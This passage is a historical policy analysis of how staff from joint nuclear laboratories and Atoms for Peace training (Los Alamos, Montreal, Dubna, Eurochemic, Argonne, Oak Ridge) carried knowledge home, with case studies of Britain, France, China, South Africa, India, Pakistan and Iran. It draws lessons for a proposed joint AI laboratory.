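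The Dutch had tightened security in their centrifuge programme after Khan, but Germany did not learn the same lesson until the Iraqi case became known. URENCO's investigation in the 1990s found no evidence that any of its staff had been involved. The company then severely restricted access for consultants and contractors, the kind of outsiders through whom both Pakistan and Iraq had obtained its designs.

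## What happened when joint nuclear laboratories sent their staff home?

Khan and the German engineers who helped Iraq passed on URENCO's designs against the wishes of the governments behind the consortium. The founders of a joint laboratory, by contrast, invite nationals of other states to work there, knowing that many will later go home.

Four laboratories from the 1940s and 1950s are the closest nuclear precedents for a joint AI laboratory. At Los Alamos, British scientists worked on the bomb. In Montreal, other British scientists designed reactors with French and Canadian colleagues. At Dubna, north of Moscow, Chinese and North Korean physicists did research alongside Soviet ones. At Mol in Belgium, the company Eurochemic taught engineers from across Western Europe to reprocess spent fuel.

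### The British at Los Alamos

Britain had done its own bomb research before it joined the American project. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, worked out that a fairly small mass of uranium-235 would explode. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, calls Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, in September 1941. But wartime Britain lacked the steel and skilled labour for even a pilot enrichment plant. According to Fakley (1983), in *The British Mission*, Britain spent about half a million pounds on the work in 1943, when the estimated cost of the American project had already passed a billion dollars. James Chadwick, the senior British scientist in the negotiations, concluded that his colleagues would be more useful in America.

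Fakley counts 19 British staff at Los Alamos. He lists two consultants, Niels Bohr and Geoffrey Taylor, separately, which may be why other counts exceed twenty. The Americans assigned the 19 to existing groups, mostly working on implosion and bomb assembly, and six of the British staff became heads of joint groups. James Tuck, a member of the British team, suggested the explosive lenses that made a highly symmetrical implosion possible. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, praised the British contribution but said the United States could have managed without it.

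The mission's access had one large gap, because no British scientist joined the groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy. This gap explains Britain's later trouble with crucibles, which delayed the work for a while but did not stop Britain from casting a plutonium core by 1952.

The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946, then tried to close off the rest. It created a category of "restricted data", which covered civilian as well as military information, and passing such data on could carry the death penalty. As Brown describes, the bill had originally offered some international exchange. In February 1946, while Congress was debating it, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included a British physicist, Alan Nunn May. The section headed "Dissemination of Information" soon became "Control of Information". British scientists still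 working in the United States lost access to papers they had written only days earlier.

The members of the British mission still remembered what was in the papers. The Act denied Britain new American results, but the mission had already spent up to two years inside the laboratory. Baracca (2012), in *The Global Diffusion of Nuclear Technology*, describes American policy at the time as a bet on a long monopoly and judges it superficial in hindsight. The Act may have hastened the outcome it was meant to prevent, because Britain had a group of trained people and had now lost its main reason for leaving the work to an ally. In January 1947, after the Act had overridden the wartime agreements, British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly.

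Several of the returning scientists took leading positions. William Penney, who had worked on the explosives side at Los Alamos, directed the design of the British bomb. Klaus Fuchs became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the new atomic research establishment.

Britain tested a plutonium device off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, less than six years after the decision. By then it had built a uranium plant, two plutonium-producing reactors and a separation plant. The design had also moved away from the American original, partly, according to Dennis, because the British feared their weapon might arm itself and had trouble with the American practice of finishing the assembly in flight. Turning the device into a dependable weapon took longer. *First Waltz*, an article on the first British bomb to enter service, describes the early examples as hand-crafted prototypes that the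 Royal Air Force received before engineers had tested the components properly.

Fakley is certain that the wartime mission benefited Britain considerably. He worked for the Ministry of Defence, drew on the official history, and had his text edited by Penney, so his view is close to a participant's. He also reports that when Britain and the United States resumed full cooperation in 1958, they found that their weapons technology had developed in remarkably similar ways over the previous eleven years. Britain developed its hydrogen bomb in those years, and nobody could have brought the design home from Los Alamos in 1946 because the Americans did not yet have a workable one. Much of the later similarity must therefore have come from British research. Britain still received some technical information under a limited agreement in 1948, but Fuchs's exposure as a spy in February 1950 ended any real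 prospect of a joint programme.

### Montreal and the French

The Montreal laboratory was set up in Canada partly because American officials distrusted foreigners. When France fell in 1940, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski escaped to Cambridge with the French stock of heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can run in natural uranium. British officials later wanted to move their group to the United States. American officials objected that only one of its six senior scientists was British, and were also wary of French patent claims. The group went to Canada instead. The first staff reached Montreal at the end of 1942, and the laboratory eventually employed more than 300 people, about half of them Canadian.

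At first the laboratory's staff had little to work with. Canada produced uranium and heavy water, but the United States controlled the supply and cut the laboratory off when relations with Britain broke down. After the two governments reconciled in August 1943, the Americans agreed to help with a heavy-water reactor. They refused to explain how to separate plutonium from spent fuel, but they supplied some irradiated uranium, which the chemists in Canada used to develop their own separation methods. That gave the chemists more practice than reading American instructions would have.

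Kowarski led the construction of a very small reactor called ZEEP at Chalk River, the laboratory's site in Ontario, which started up on 5 September 1945. France founded its atomic energy commission, the CEA, the following month. Pierre Auger, who had headed experimental physics in Montreal, became one of its first commissioners. Kowarski took charge of building reactors, and two chemists from Montreal, Bertrand Goldschmidt and Jules Guéron, ran much of the chemical work. The first French reactor started up in December 1948. Like ZEEP, it used heavy water and produced almost no power. In November 1949 Goldschmidt's team separated the first French plutonium, about a milligram.

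The French had brought some of this knowledge to Canada. Halban and Kowarski had been experimenting on chain reactions in Paris since 1939, and the French group had applied for patents on controlling a chain reaction and on using heavy water in a reactor. They would probably have built a reactor after the war even without working in Montreal. They are more likely to have learned plutonium chemistry at the laboratory, since nobody in France had handled plutonium before the war and the Americans published little about separating it until 1955.

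Some of the best-known details depend on memoirs. Goldschmidt later described how the French scientists secretly told General de Gaulle about the bomb when he visited Ottawa in July 1944. If Goldschmidt's memory is right, knowledge from the laboratory reached a government outside the project a year before Hiroshima, in a conversation of a few minutes. De Gaulle would have learned that a bomb was coming, but nothing about how to make one.

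France still had a lot to work out for itself. Its large plutonium-producing reactors at Marcoule used graphite instead of heavy water. The French scientists had not worked on bomb design in Canada, because nobody there was doing it. France did not test a weapon until February 1960, fourteen years after the Montreal laboratory closed.

Britain also gained from Montreal. John Cockcroft, the laboratory's director from 1944, went on to run Harwell. A larger reactor that his British staff had designed in Canada started up at Harwell in July 1948, and the experience helped with the production reactors at Windscale. British chemists at Chalk River developed the process that Windscale first used to separate its plutonium. Britain therefore learned in Canada some of what the Americans had withheld from its scientists at Los Alamos.

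The Soviet Union also benefited, though it was not a partner. Nunn May, whose arrest had helped to toughen the American law, had worked in the Montreal laboratory and passed information to Soviet intelligence. He was British, so he would have passed any test of nationality. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian physicist who had worked with him in Montreal and later moved to Harwell, disappeared to the Soviet Union in October 1950.

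Other staff never went home, or were already home in Canada. George Placzek, a Czech who led theoretical physics in Montreal, moved to Los Alamos and headed a group there. Carson Mark, a Canadian mathematician, followed him and later led Los Alamos's theoretical division for a quarter of a century. Canada had the most staff in the Montreal laboratory and never built a bomb, although it kept the reactors, including one that was for a time the most powerful research reactor in the world.

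### Dubna

In March 1956 eleven communist states, including China and North Korea, agreed to set up the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna. The institute took over two Soviet laboratories and their particle accelerators, and its scientists studied the structure of the nucleus and the behaviour of subatomic particles. It did not design weapons, and the Soviet bomb laboratories were elsewhere and closed to the visiting scientists.

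Wang Ganchang was the most prominent Chinese physicist at Dubna. He arrived in 1956, led an international group that discovered a new antiparticle, and served as a deputy director of the institute. He went home at the end of 1960, a few months after the Soviet Union withdrew its technical experts from China. In 1961 he joined the Chinese weapons programme, where he directed the explosives experiments for an implosion bomb. Zhou Guangzhao, a younger theorist who had spent about four years at Dubna, also joined the programme that year. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

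Wang already knew how to run difficult experiments when he reached Dubna, so this is a weaker case of a joint laboratory supplying a bomb programme than the dates alone suggest. He had taken his doctorate in Berlin in the early 1930s under Lise Meitner, one of the discoverers of fission, and had more than twenty years of research behind him. His work at Dubna kept him in practice and taught him about large accelerators, but knowledge of accelerators does not help in casting high explosives. Zhou was in his late twenties when he arrived, so his years there probably shaped him more.

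According to a frequently told story, a Soviet adviser gave the Chinese a figure for the pressure inside an imploding bomb, but Chinese theorists calculating it by hand kept getting a different answer. Zhou then used a general argument from physics to show that the Soviet figure could not be right, and the team went on with its own. The story comes from the recollections of Chinese participants, published decades later in a country that celebrates these scientists as national heroes. If it is accurate, Zhou contributed the judgement of a very good theorist, which he could have acquired at any first-rate physics institute.

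China had more direct sources of help than Dubna. Under a separate agreement of October 1957, the Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb and design data. It broke the promise in 1959, after supplying much of the equipment for an enrichment plant. Deng Jiaxian, who led the theoretical design of the first Chinese bomb, had studied at Purdue University and had not worked at Dubna. Dubna fits Carrigan's pattern of early training abroad, but Chinese physicists also trained elsewhere.

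Dubna's contribution to North Korea's nuclear capability is harder to judge. North Koreans worked there from the start. Common estimates are that several hundred North Korean nuclear specialists trained in the Soviet Union, but those totals combine Dubna with universities and reactor institutes, and there is little reliable information about what individuals studied or did later. North Korea also had a Soviet-supplied research reactor to learn on from the mid-1960s. Its first nuclear test came in 2006, fifty years after it joined the institute, and by then most of the scientists who went in the 1950s would have retired or died.

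### Eurochemic

Eurochemic's staff learned reprocessing, one of the two processes that produce material for a weapon. Thirteen European governments founded the company in December 1957 to develop the recycling of spent fuel, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *EUROCHEMIC 1956-90*. In the late 1950s only two modest plants in Europe did any reprocessing, Windscale in Britain and Marcoule in France, according to Eurochemic's own history. Britain did not join, so France was the only member with a plant of its own, and the other governments were paying for experience they could not get at home.

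Belgium had supplied the United States with uranium from the Congo and received privileged access to civilian nuclear knowledge in return. According to a Eurochemic brochure, the Belgian government wanted the plant in Belgium to keep the lead this access had given it. The company built the plant at Mol, next to the national nuclear research centre.

The members' engineers had wide access because they designed and ran the plant together. Their method used an organic solvent to draw uranium and plutonium out of dissolved fuel, leaving most of the radioactive waste behind. The United States had developed this method and published the essential chemistry by the time Eurochemic was founded. The staff could therefore learn the theory without Mol, but they needed somewhere to practise running the process behind thick shielding, repairing equipment too radioactive to touch, and keeping plutonium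 solutions from collecting in a shape that could start a chain reaction.

The plant did not start running until 1966. According to the European Nuclear Society, over the next eight years it reprocessed 182 tonnes of natural and low-enriched uranium and 30.6 tonnes of fuel containing highly enriched uranium. Working there gave staff industrial training on a scale that a university course could not have offered.

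The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency praises Eurochemic as a training ground for specialists but admits that it failed to produce a joint industrial policy. The agency succeeded the body that set up the company, so it has some reason to stress the training, but the staff's later careers support its claim. Some early employees later held senior posts in nuclear companies and public bodies. One of the company's directors, the Swiss chemist Rudolf Rometsch, left in 1969 to run the IAEA's safeguards department, where he was responsible for checking that other countries were not misusing plants like the one at Mol.

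Several members went ahead with national projects. West Germany opened a pilot plant at Karlsruhe in 1971, and Italy had one at Saluggia. Eurochemic moved into managing radioactive waste. None of the members that lacked nuclear weapons in 1957 later used what their engineers had learned to build them, although Sweden and Switzerland seriously considered building weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. They gave up the idea for political and strategic reasons, and a shortage of people who could separate plutonium does not seem to have been decisive.

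Eurochemic's methods spread further than its staff. The French engineering firm Saint-Gobain, which had led the design of the Mol plant, agreed in the 1970s to build a large reprocessing plant in Pakistan, but France cancelled the contract in 1978 under American pressure. Western analysts have reported that North Korea's reprocessing plant at Yongbyon resembles the one at Mol, whose design Eurochemic had described in published reports. If so, North Korea benefited considerably from the project without ever being a member or sending anyone.

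### What would they have learned anyway?

The four laboratories gave their staff very different things to take home.

| Laboratory | Who took knowledge home | What they worked on | What some of them did next | What their countries still had to work out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | British scientists | Implosion, bomb assembly and theory, but not plutonium chemistry or metallurgy | Led the design of the British bomb | Making and casting plutonium, and a weapon fit for service |
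| Montreal and Chalk River | French and British scientists | Heavy-water reactors and methods of separating plutonium | Ran reactor and chemistry work at the CEA and Harwell | Large production reactors, and for France the whole bomb design |
| Dubna | Chinese and North Koreans, among others | Particle and nuclear physics | Joined the Chinese bomb programme; North Korean careers are mostly unknown | Nearly everything specific to a bomb |
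| Eurochemic | Engineers and chemists from the member states | Industrial reprocessing | Joined national nuclear companies, public bodies and the IAEA | Larger plants |

Any figure for the time that returning staff saved would be a guess, because no country ran its nuclear programme both with and without them. Comparing Britain with France gives a rough idea. Both took about five years from the start of bomb development to a first test, although France had nobody who had worked at Los Alamos, so the British veterans are unlikely to have saved their country a decade. But France started in 1955, when much more information was public, and it had already separated plutonium and was building production reactors, while Britain had to do nearly everything at once. The evidence is consistent with a saving of a few years or less.

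A joint laboratory's contribution is easiest to see where its staff went home and repeated a job they had done there. Kowarski built a small heavy-water reactor in Canada and then another in France. Goldschmidt separated plutonium in both countries. But the link between the work at Dubna and China's later weapon is much weaker, and China mostly gained able physicists whom it could have trained elsewhere.

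CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, is a weaker precedent than any of these. Twelve governments founded it in 1954 under a convention that rules out any "concern with work for military requirements" and requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Kowarski also joined its staff, after his years at the CEA. CERN's scientists learn to build accelerators and detectors, and a returning physicist has no secret process to pass on.

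In its early years CERN did much the same kind of physics as Dubna. The outcomes differed mainly because the staff's home governments did. China was starting a bomb programme and could order its physicists to join it. Most of CERN's member states had no such programme, and Britain and France already had their own specialists. CERN's good record is therefore weak evidence about a laboratory that does sensitive work, or one whose members include states that badly want the capability. Anyone who takes it as the model for a "CERN for AI" would first have to show that the new laboratory's staff would take home as little sensitive knowledge as CERN's did.

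## Did scientists trained under peaceful nuclear cooperation go on to build weapons?

Some of these scientists did go on to build weapons, and a few came to run the weapons programmes. Many more people learned nuclear technology through Atoms for Peace, an American civilian programme, than through any of the joint laboratories. It began with President Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations in December 1953, in which he offered to share the peaceful uses of atomic energy. In 1954, Congress loosened the 1946 secrecy law. By the end of 1959, more than 2,500 people from 70 countries had trained or were training at the facilities of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and its contractors.

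In March 1977, nearly three years after India's first nuclear test, two House subcommittee chairmen asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether this training was helping to spread nuclear weapons. GAO concluded in *Difficulties in Determining If Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation* (1979) that nobody could measure the contribution accurately, but it did learn a good deal about who had come and what they had studied.

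### The schools at Argonne and Oak Ridge

The AEC opened the International School of Nuclear Science and Engineering at Argonne, near Chicago, in March 1955. Its first class had 40 students from 20 countries, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *International School focused on peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996). By the time the school closed in 1960, 413 foreigners from 44 countries had attended.

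The course taught most of the steps in a civilian nuclear programme, including how to purify reactor materials from ore, make them into components, design and operate reactors, and process irradiated material. The school encouraged governments to send small groups whose members would specialise in different areas, so that together they would take home an understanding of the whole nuclear field.

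A more advanced institute replaced the school in 1960 and taught 256 foreigners from 29 countries before it closed in 1965. They did more of their own research than the school's students had, and could study high-temperature methods of reprocessing spent fuel. From 1959 to 1965, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee also ran a year-long course that trained science and engineering graduates as nuclear engineers. It took 115 foreigners from 26 countries and covered methods of separating isotopes, the chemical separation of reactor products and the hazards of handling plutonium.

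All this teaching was unclassified. GAO had to rely largely on old course descriptions, which list the topics but give little idea of how deeply lecturers covered them. A class on isotope separation may have taught no more than a good textbook.

Other foreigners came to do research, which probably taught them more of the practical skill that textbooks leave out. About 13,500 people from outside the Soviet bloc did research at the AEC's laboratories and their successors between 1955 and February 1977. Many worked in fields such as biology, and few were exposed to the most sensitive subjects. GAO counted 17 foreigners at Argonne who had done research related to reprocessing or enrichment. Oak Ridge listed 44 with some exposure to the plutonium fuel cycle, including people who were only likely to have seen relevant documents, and Brookhaven had at least nine.

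GAO's figures for four countries that later caused concern, with Japan for comparison, are as follows.

| Country | Argonne school, 1955–60 | Argonne institute, 1960–65 | Oak Ridge school, 1959–65 | Research participants, 1955–77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 15 | 50 | 8 | 1,367 |
| Iran | 3 | 3 | 5 | 162 |
| Pakistan | 21 | 3 | 12 | 135 |
| South Africa | 1 | 10 | 5 | 94 |
| Japan | 30 | 75 | 16 | 970 |

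The AEC followed up with some of its early trainees to see whether they were using their skills, and reported in 1960 that many held leading positions at home. GAO's list of Argonne alumni, which gives posts without names, includes the chairman of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission and the head of South Africa's Atomic Energy Board and enrichment corporation. Others ran atomic energy bodies in Egypt, South Korea and Taiwan, directed industrial and pilot plants for Spain's nuclear agency, or did senior research in Yugoslavia. All seven countries pursued nuclear weapons or explored the idea at some point. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GAO picked these alumni as examples and may have looked first at the countries that worried Congress. By 1979 neither the government nor the laboratories routinely tracked what former trainees were doing, so GAO could not say how typical these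 alumni were.

### Why officials thought the training was safe

The AEC closed its schools in 1965 because universities and foreign centres had begun to offer similar courses, not because it feared proliferation. American officials reasoned that even trained specialists could not build a bomb without enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so they put most of their effort into safeguarding the material.

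Defenders of the training also argued that the United States had already given away much of the information. At a conference in 1955, delegates from 73 countries exchanged more than 1,000 papers, many containing previously secret material. The AEC also sent abroad 87 libraries of about 60,000 documents each. Laboratory officials told GAO that most foreign researchers had the necessary theory before they arrived. At least 23 other countries offered nuclear training. Officials also thought the United States would have more influence over foreign programmes by taking part in them than by staying away. Several university teachers went further and said that if nuclear engineering courses were relevant to proliferation, so were primary school lessons in reading and arithmetic.

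Few places could teach someone to handle plutonium, which the joke leaves out. GAO also found a weakness in the main argument when it looked at the staff of the American weapons programmes at Los Alamos and Livermore. Of about 1,150 people, only 75 had a background in nuclear engineering or another nuclear subject, while 380 were general physicists. GAO thought nuclear training might still be vital for a developing country, which would have to produce plutonium or enriched uranium first. The United States had been making both for decades, so its designers could take the supply for granted.

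The officials' argument therefore holds only if a country cannot make its own material outside safeguards, and some of the training at Argonne and Oak Ridge covered how to make it.

### South Africa

J.W. de Villiers is the clearest link between an American school and a bomb programme. He was one of five South African laboratory heads who trained at Argonne, according to Carrigan, and he later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. According to a history published by ISIS, an American institute that studies proliferation, many people believe he led the board's work on nuclear explosives in the 1970s. He told the institute that he had ordered the closure of a test site in the Kalahari Desert after foreign intelligence services discovered it in August 1977. The South African on GAO's list may have been someone other than de Villiers. If so, Argonne alumni ran both the uranium enrichment and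 the bomb's development.

Waldo Stumpf, who later headed the same organisation under a new name, trained in West Germany, where he worked on the fast breeder reactor programme at Karlsruhe. He told Carrigan that in the early 1960s South Africa sent students overseas for general postgraduate training, and a few to foreign nuclear facilities under Atoms for Peace.

A.J. Roux, who founded the South African programme, said it owed its progress "in large measure to the training and assistance so willingly provided" by the United States. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (Pabian, 1995) dates the remark to late 1976, while *South African Nuclear Program* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) dates a longer version to 1966. The later date seems more likely, since Roux was looking back on the programme's "early years". By then the United States had stopped sending reactor fuel,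 and he had a reason to remind Americans how closely they had been involved.

His remark also does not distinguish training from equipment. The United States supplied South Africa with a research reactor, SAFARI-1, which started up in 1965. Over the next ten years, the United States also supplied about 100 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium to fuel it, nearly enough for two bombs of the South African design. But the reactor and its fuel stayed under safeguards, and South Africa produced the uranium for its weapons in a plant it built itself.

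That project began in secret in the 1960s, in a small warehouse in central Pretoria. The team spun uranium gas at high speed inside a stationary tube, so that the heavier and lighter molecules left by different openings. They had this working on a laboratory scale by the end of 1967. The full plant first produced highly enriched uranium in 1978 and had made enough for one device by late 1979.

Sources disagree about how much of this was South African. The Wisconsin Project's *South Africa's Nuclear Autopsy* says West Germany supplied the key technology in the early 1970s. ISIS considers such claims exaggerated because the separating parts differed from the German ones, and it credits the plant's success to years of trial and error by local scientists and technicians. Some of its informants had worked on the project and had reason to stress their independence, but Western government experts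 told ISIS the same thing. The 1967 laboratory work also came before the supposed transfer. South Africa did buy many parts abroad, and when it couldn't get a seal for the compressors, its engineers had to work out how to make one.

American institutions refused direct South African requests for training in enrichment. In August 1976, South Africa's enrichment corporation tried to place a scientist in American research on separating uranium isotopes with lasers. Los Alamos, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of California at Berkeley turned him down. The work at the two universities was unclassified, so either could have taken him without telling the government. MIT consulted officials informally, while Berkeley did not notify the office in charge of the research.

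The bomb itself needed fewer people. De Villiers said only three engineers did the early work on ballistics and the theory of implosion. South Africa chose a gun design, which the physicists in Livermore's experiment had thought would be much quicker to finish than implosion. Its engineers tested a full-scale model with natural uranium in 1976 and had a complete device, apart from the enriched uranium, by mid-1977. They then waited two years for the plant to produce enough.

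Foreign training therefore helped South Africa more with the long job of making the uranium than with designing the bomb. It taught staff how to work with nuclear materials and run a research programme, but not the process they used to make the uranium, which they worked out at home.

### India

The leaders of India's programme mostly studied at ordinary foreign universities before Atoms for Peace began. Homi Bhabha, who founded the programme, was a physicist at Cambridge in the 1930s. Homi Sethna, a chemical engineer with a degree from the University of Michigan, led the construction of the reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay, and chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission at the time of the 1974 test. Raja Ramanna, who directed the team that built the device, had a doctorate from London.

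P.K. Iyengar is a better example of someone who learned through peaceful nuclear cooperation. He worked at Chalk River in Canada as a young physicist in the 1950s, and later had a leading part in the physics of the 1974 device. He also led the construction of a small plutonium-fuelled reactor that helped the designers understand how plutonium behaved. He reportedly got the idea from a Soviet reactor he saw on a visit to Dubna. By contrast, Rajagopala Chidambaram, another senior member of the team, earned his doctorate in Bangalore.

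Far more Indians went to the United States at lower levels. The three American schools took 73 of them, and India sent more researchers to the AEC's laboratories than any country except Britain. GAO doesn't say how many of these people later worked on the bomb. India also received 14 of the 65 fellowships in reprocessing that the IAEA awarded between 1958 and 1976, more than any other country. Seven of them came in 1975, the year after India exploded a plutonium device. Awarding these fellowships looks careless in hindsight, but they cannot explain the 1974 test, because the Trombay plant had been separating plutonium since the mid-1960s.

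Foreign equipment and materials contributed to the test more directly. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada supplied, and an American firm helped design the plant at Trombay. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, the AEC sold India ten tons of heavy water for CIRUS in February 1955, years before the reactor was ready. That September, Isidor Rabi, the physicist who chaired the AEC's main advisory committee, warned the State Department that without effective international controls even India "would go into the weapons business" once it was producing plutonium. Canada and the United States nevertheless relied on India's promise to use the reactor peacefully and did not require inspections.

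India had both trained people and plutonium outside safeguards, so its test does not show whether training would have been safe if the plutonium had been safeguarded. If Canada had insisted on inspections, India's engineers would have needed another source of plutonium. They might have been able to build one, since they had already built a reprocessing plant with only limited help.

### Pakistan

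Spector (1984) reports in *Nuclear Proliferation Today* that 37 Pakistani scientists were trained in the United States between 1955 and 1965. GAO's figures for the three schools add up to 36, so the two counts probably cover mostly the same people.

One of them was almost certainly Munir Ahmad Khan, who had studied at Argonne in the 1950s and was chairman of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC) when GAO published its list. In early 1972, less than two months after taking power, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto called Pakistan's leading scientists to a meeting at Multan and told them that the country would build atomic weapons. He replaced the head of the PAEC, Ishrat Usmani, who reportedly opposed the idea, with Munir Khan, who supported it. Usmani was also a foreign-trained physicist, with a doctorate from London.

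The PAEC designed Pakistan's first nuclear weapons under Munir Khan. Riazuddin, a theorist with a Cambridge doctorate, led much of the theoretical work. By Pakistani accounts, he was asked to join in late 1972 while at a physics centre in Trieste that the IAEA helped to run for scientists from developing countries. Samar Mubarakmand, who led the team at the 1998 tests, had a doctorate from Oxford. These men had studied physics abroad but had to learn bomb design at home, using published documents and help from China.

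In a testament written in 1978 while awaiting execution, Bhutto claimed to have planned all this. He said he had given "the highest priority to train thousands of nuclear scientists in foreign countries" and that Pakistan now had the brainpower. He was defending his record, and his figure is hard to reconcile with the 36 places at the American schools, even allowing for the students who went to Britain, Canada and elsewhere. Most of the American courses also took place before 1965, when Bhutto was a minister but could not yet commit the country to a bomb.

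Pakistan's first weapons used uranium, rather than plutonium, from centrifuges that A.Q. Khan had copied from URENCO. The country's American research reactor and Canadian power reactor were both under safeguards. French and Belgian companies helped to build a small, secret reprocessing plant near Rawalpindi, which could have produced 10 to 20 kilograms of plutonium a year. The PAEC's foreign-trained physicists and engineers could design a weapon, but without Khan they would have taken longer to get the uranium for it.

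*Nuclear programs in India and Pakistan* describes the technology and training from Atoms for Peace as the platform for both countries' later weapons work. This is a fair summary, but the trained people were probably more important than the technology for Pakistan because, unlike India, it could not take plutonium from a reactor that foreigners had supplied for peaceful use.

### Iran

Iran's largest training schemes came later than the others, and its government paid for them. In the mid-1970s the Shah was planning a large nuclear power industry and needed engineers. Iran's atomic energy organisation paid MIT to add classes to its nuclear engineering programme, and two groups of 25 Iranians took the course between 1975 and 1978. GAO looked at three American universities in 1977 and found 145 foreign graduate students of nuclear engineering, including 48 from Iran and 21 from Taiwan, the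 next largest group.

Oak Ridge began a two-year course for Iranians in mid-1978. They were to study reactor design, radioactive waste and the use of hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. The Department of Energy waived about $162,000 of its usual charges after the State Department pointed out that American firms hoped to sell Iran six to eight reactors. The course ended in early 1979, when the money from Iran stopped. The revolution brought down the Shah's government that winter, and many of the country's nuclear specialists left or stayed abroad.

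Ali Akbar Salehi, who earned a doctorate in nuclear engineering at MIT in 1977, later headed Iran's atomic energy organisation twice, in years when it was greatly expanding its enrichment work. But his known role was in the declared programme. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments identified as the leader of the secret weapons work, by most accounts studied in Iran.

In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. The work is not known to have produced a weapon. It is hard to see how the American courses contributed to what Iran did achieve. Its first centrifuges came from A.Q. Khan's network, and its engineers learned for themselves to wear gloves when assembling them. An American research reactor from the 1960s was more directly useful, because Iranian scientists later irradiated uranium in it and separated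 small amounts of plutonium.

Iran also found new places to send its staff. Carrigan reports that as late as 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. Russia was building a power reactor for Iran at Bushehr, which probably explains much of this training. Learning to run a power reactor does little to prepare someone to build centrifuges, so the number of trainees is a poor measure of how much closer Iran came to a bomb.

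### Do successful programmes train their own people?

Carrigan argued in 2007 that countries developing nuclear weapons nearly always send some of their scientists abroad to learn, and almost never hire foreigners for significant work. The scientists go early in a programme, to laboratories whose work may be relevant to weapons, and the country needs less foreign training as they return. She sees the same pattern from Britain, France and China in the 1950s to Pakistan, India, Iraq and Iran, but she examines only South Africa in detail.

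The claim about training abroad fits all four countries here, though the motive needs qualifying. Carrigan writes that governments often send people abroad under the guise of an energy programme, but many South African and Pakistani trainees left before their governments had decided to build a bomb. South Africa authorised research on explosives in 1971, supposedly for mining and construction, and its former officials disagree about whether the purpose became military in 1974 or a few years later. A South African student at Argonne in 1960 could honestly have said that he planned to work on power stations. The same may have been true of A.Q. Khan when he joined FDO.

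Her claim about foreigners is strongest for South Africa. Its weapons effort needed about a thousand experts, but the government gave top-secret clearance only to people born in the country who held no other citizenship. The leaders of the Indian and Pakistani programmes were also citizens. Foreigners still did important work for India and Pakistan as employees of the companies that supplied reactors and reprocessing plants. A government could buy a plant from a foreign firm without letting the firm's engineers into its weapons laboratory.

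Other cases fit Carrigan's pattern less well. Iraq made its best progress on centrifuges with help from German engineers, and Vyacheslav Danilenko seems to have taught Iranians about detonators. Neither country is known to have finished a bomb, so Carrigan could reply that they were not successes, but she counts both among the countries that follow her pattern. Two successful programmes also depended on foreigners. European refugees were central to the Manhattan Project, and captured German and Austrian specialists developed centrifuges for the Soviet Union. "Almost never" is therefore too strong for the early programmes, though it reasonably describes who designed the bombs in South Africa, India and Pakistan.

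If Carrigan is broadly right, governments have often watched the wrong people. After 1991 the United States spent money to keep former Soviet weapons scientists from leaving for countries that wanted a bomb, but both the American and Russian governments gave little attention to the foreigners coming to Russia to study.

Her pattern is much less useful for predicting which countries will build weapons, because she looked mainly at countries that had built them or come close. Japan sent 121 people to the three American schools, more than India and Pakistan together. Italy sent 55 and Spain 42, both more than Pakistan. Japan, Italy and Spain also educated scientists at home, sent them abroad and brought many back to run national programmes, but none has built a bomb.

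## Did the training make a difference, or would those states have succeeded anyway?

Most countries that sent people abroad for nuclear training, including Japan, Italy and Spain, never built nuclear weapons. Students from 44 countries attended the Argonne school between 1955 and 1960, and five of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons: France, India, Israel (which has never confirmed it), Pakistan and South Africa. A prediction in 1960 that none of the 44 would build a bomb would have been right for the other 39, or almost nine in ten.

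Seven countries built their first nuclear weapon after the school opened. They were the same five Argonne countries plus China and North Korea, which did not send students to Argonne but had physicists at Dubna. So 71 per cent of the new nuclear powers had sent people to Argonne, although only 11 per cent of the Argonne countries built a bomb. The 71 per cent figure reflects the pattern Carrigan described.

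A host government deciding whether to admit a country's students needs the 11 per cent figure. The 71 per cent figure is more useful to an intelligence analyst, who can expect a weapons programme to include people who studied abroad. To judge whether the training made a difference, we also need to look at the countries that sent nobody to the school. Roughly 40 to 60 of these had no nuclear weapons at the time, depending on whether we include the African states that became independent in 1960. Two of them, China and North Korea, later built a bomb, or 3 to 5 per cent. On this crude comparison, a country that sent students to Argonne was two to four times as likely to end up with nuclear weapons.

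That ratio deserves little weight. France was already working towards a bomb with people who had learned the work in Montreal, and South Africa sent only one student to the school. Much of the comparison group had training too, since by the end of 1959 the AEC alone had taught people from 70 countries.

A bigger problem is that the countries on the Argonne list already differed from other countries. They had governments interested in nuclear energy and universities that could produce suitable students. A government that wanted a bomb had another reason to send people, and probably to send more of them. Training and weapons would then be correlated even if the students had learned nothing useful. A frightened government might also want both a bomb and an alliance with a powerful country, and the alliance might include training.

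### What the statistical studies counted

Political scientists have tried to address this problem by following many countries year by year and adjusting for differences such as wealth and military rivalry. The broadest claim against training is in *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009), which concludes that even ostensibly "innocuous" help, such as training nuclear scientists, makes states more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. Its data cover more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that governments signed between 1950 and 2000.

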